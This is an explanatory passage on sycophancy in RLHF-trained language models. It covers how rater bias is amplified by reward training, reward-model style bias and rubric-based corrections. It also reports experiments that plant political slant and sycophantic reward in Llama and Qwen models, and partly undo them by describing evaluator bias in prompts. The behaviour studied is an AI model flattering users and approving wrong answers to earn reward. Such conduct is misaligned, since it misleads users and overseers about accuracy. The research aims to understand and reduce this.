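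Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is a bias that researchers didn't have to plant. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues found agreement with a user's views to be among the best predictors of which answer people preferred in the HH-RLHF dataset. They also found that people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. The 2026 paper also cites a comparison of 17 models in which alignment training increased sycophancy, while larger size and training in reasoning strengthened resistance to it.

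*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) links biased comparisons to a biased reward and then to a more biased policy. A small bias can grow because standard preference training multiplies an answer's odds by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is a constant that sets how far the policy may move from its starting point. If people pick the agreeable answer 60% of the time when two answers are otherwise equal, the reward difference is 0.405. With β = 0.1, a policy that started by giving each answer equally often would give the agreeable one about 98% of the time after training.

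People may also fail to notice when a recorded preference isn't theirs. In Wu's study, 50 people compared chatbot answers and explained their choices. In 200 trials, Wu secretly showed them the rejected answer as if they had chosen it. Participants failed to detect 91% of the swaps. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds that raters who work under the same conditions may share biases, and checking whether they agree won't remove those biases.

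A biased model doesn't prove that its overseers were biased in the same way. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) measured features such as flattery, padding and vagueness, which on average correlated at +0.36 with trained models' preferences but −0.12 with people's. Some of the bias must have come from elsewhere, such as the choice of training examples or the way the models generalised from them. *One Bias After Another* (2026) warns that reward models trained on open preference data are likely to favour the writing styles of the model families that dominate the data.

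A designer who can identify a bias can sometimes reduce it. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) replaces a single learned score with a rubric of separate criteria, so a designer can change how much agreement with the user counts. In tests on three models, penalising sycophancy made the models' assessments of a text depend less on whether the user claimed to like it. The effect carried over to types of text that weren't used in training. The designer still had to decide that agreement was an error rather than something users valued.

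### Whether pretraining supplies the missing assumption

Armstrong and Mindermann argued that a learner needs normative assumptions to tell errors from values. Language models are pretrained on a huge amount of human writing, in which people regret choices, correct one another and argue about what matters. Perhaps this already gives the models the assumptions they need.

Burns and colleagues have a related hope that a weak overseer needs only to draw out what a strong model already knows. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, explain how this could work. Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first, and if pretraining has given a model a clear concept of accuracy, using that concept may be simpler than learning every mistake an overseer makes.

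Some of the evidence supports this. In the experiments of Burns and colleagues, larger students copied fewer of their overseer's errors, and further training on unlabelled text from the task improved the results. Pretraining text may already contain human answers to similar questions, which could make these tests too easy. But the students in the image-recognition test had no earlier training on labelled images, and they still outperformed their overseer.

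A pretrained model that knows what is accurate can still learn the wrong objective, because it may also have a concept of what a human rater would approve, and a mistaken rater's feedback fits that concept better. Burns and colleagues expect future models to represent human behaviour well, which would make imitating the overseer easier than it was for their student models. Their test with the overseer's opinion in the prompt suggests that the students' gains over the overseer could then disappear.

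Harris and colleagues planted two kinds of bias. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B on political answers that each took a progressive or conservative slant. When told to be unbiased, the model was even-handed on 82.0% of test pairs before this training and 49.8% afterwards. The training data overrode a tendency the model already had, although that tendency may have come partly from earlier instruction training. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, was closely related to the model that wrote the training answers, so Harris and colleagues treat the numbers as rough.

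In the second experiment, Qwen2.5-7B had to say whether a user's one-digit sum was correct. It earned 1 for rejecting a wrong sum and a varying amount, between 0.5 and 1.5, for approving one. If the amounts were spread evenly, approving a wrong sum also earned 1 on average, so a model that always agreed with the user would earn as much as an honest one, apart from small adjustments to the reward. The model's existing sycophancy remained after training. Its false-positive rate, the share of wrong sums it approved, was 47.4% before training and 47.9% after. A model of this size can presumably add one-digit numbers, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain these errors.

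Both experiments used small open models, and larger ones may behave differently. But even a perfect result couldn't show that the feedback identified the intended objective. If a model trained on the running example's judgments learns to prefer accurate answers, training has succeeded in world A but failed in world B. The result shows which objective training favours, given the model's pretraining and architecture, but only the answer key shows whether that objective was the intended one.

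A tendency learned from human writing may still be a better guide than assuming that overseers never err. Its value depends on how often it matches what people want, and experimenters can measure this only where they already know the correct answers.

Harris and colleagues propose supplying some of the missing information by describing in each training prompt how biased or suggestible its evaluator is. When people use the model, the prompt describes an unbiased or strict evaluator. Even-handedness rose from 49.8% to 64.8%, and the false-positive rate on sums fell to 21.6% on average, although three of nine training runs stayed sycophantic. Randomly assigned descriptions gave no such improvement, so the method depends on someone knowing how each evaluator errs.
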